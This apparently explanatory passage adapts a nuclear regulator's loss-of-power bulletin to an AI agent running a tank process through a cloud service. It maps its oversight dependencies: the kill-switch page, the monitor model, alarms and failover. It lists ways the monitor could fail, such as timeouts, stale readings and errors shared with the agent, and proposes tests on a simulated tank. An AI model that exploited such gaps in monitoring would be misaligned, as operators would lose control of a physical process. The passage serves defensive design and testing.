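The NRC wrote Bulletin 79-27 for electrical buses in reactors, so applying it to an AI agent is an inference. Its five steps carry over fairly easily if the cloud service takes the place of the bus. The equivalent of cold shutdown would be a closed inlet, a safely stopped process and a level the operator can still read.

1. **List the loads.** The agent, the monitor, the database and the dashboard all need the cloud service. So does any web page that the operator would use to switch the agent off.
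2. **Work out the combined effect.** The inflow stays at its last setting while the dashboard freezes, so the tank can fill for almost three hours without any visible change on the screen.
3. **Identify the alarm.** An alarm sent through the cloud would fail with the service. The controller at the plant needs to sound its own alarm when it stops hearing from the agent.
4. **Find alternatives.** The operator has the panel and the manual valve. The panel is no help if the gauge itself is wrong, so the tank also needs a second gauge.
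5. **Write the procedure.** It should say who takes over and how to delete old commands before reconnecting. Someone should also compare the recorded level with the panel before returning control to the agent.

In its answer to the NRC, Rancho Seco's owner assumed that a backup supply would take over. A plant owner could make the same mistake by assuming that the agent will switch to another cloud region. The new region might use the same login service, or the monitor might not switch with the agent. A more reliable test of that assumption than a diagram would be to disconnect the agent during a planned shutdown of the process while someone watches the valve and the dashboard.

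The bulletin's method starts with a complete loss, so it could miss the monitor timeout, the frozen level reading and a mistake that both models make. Staff would need to test these failures separately. They could delay the monitor's replies, feed both programs an old level reading, and send the monitor a command it should reject. They should do this on a simulated tank first, because a monitor that fails the last test might let the command through.
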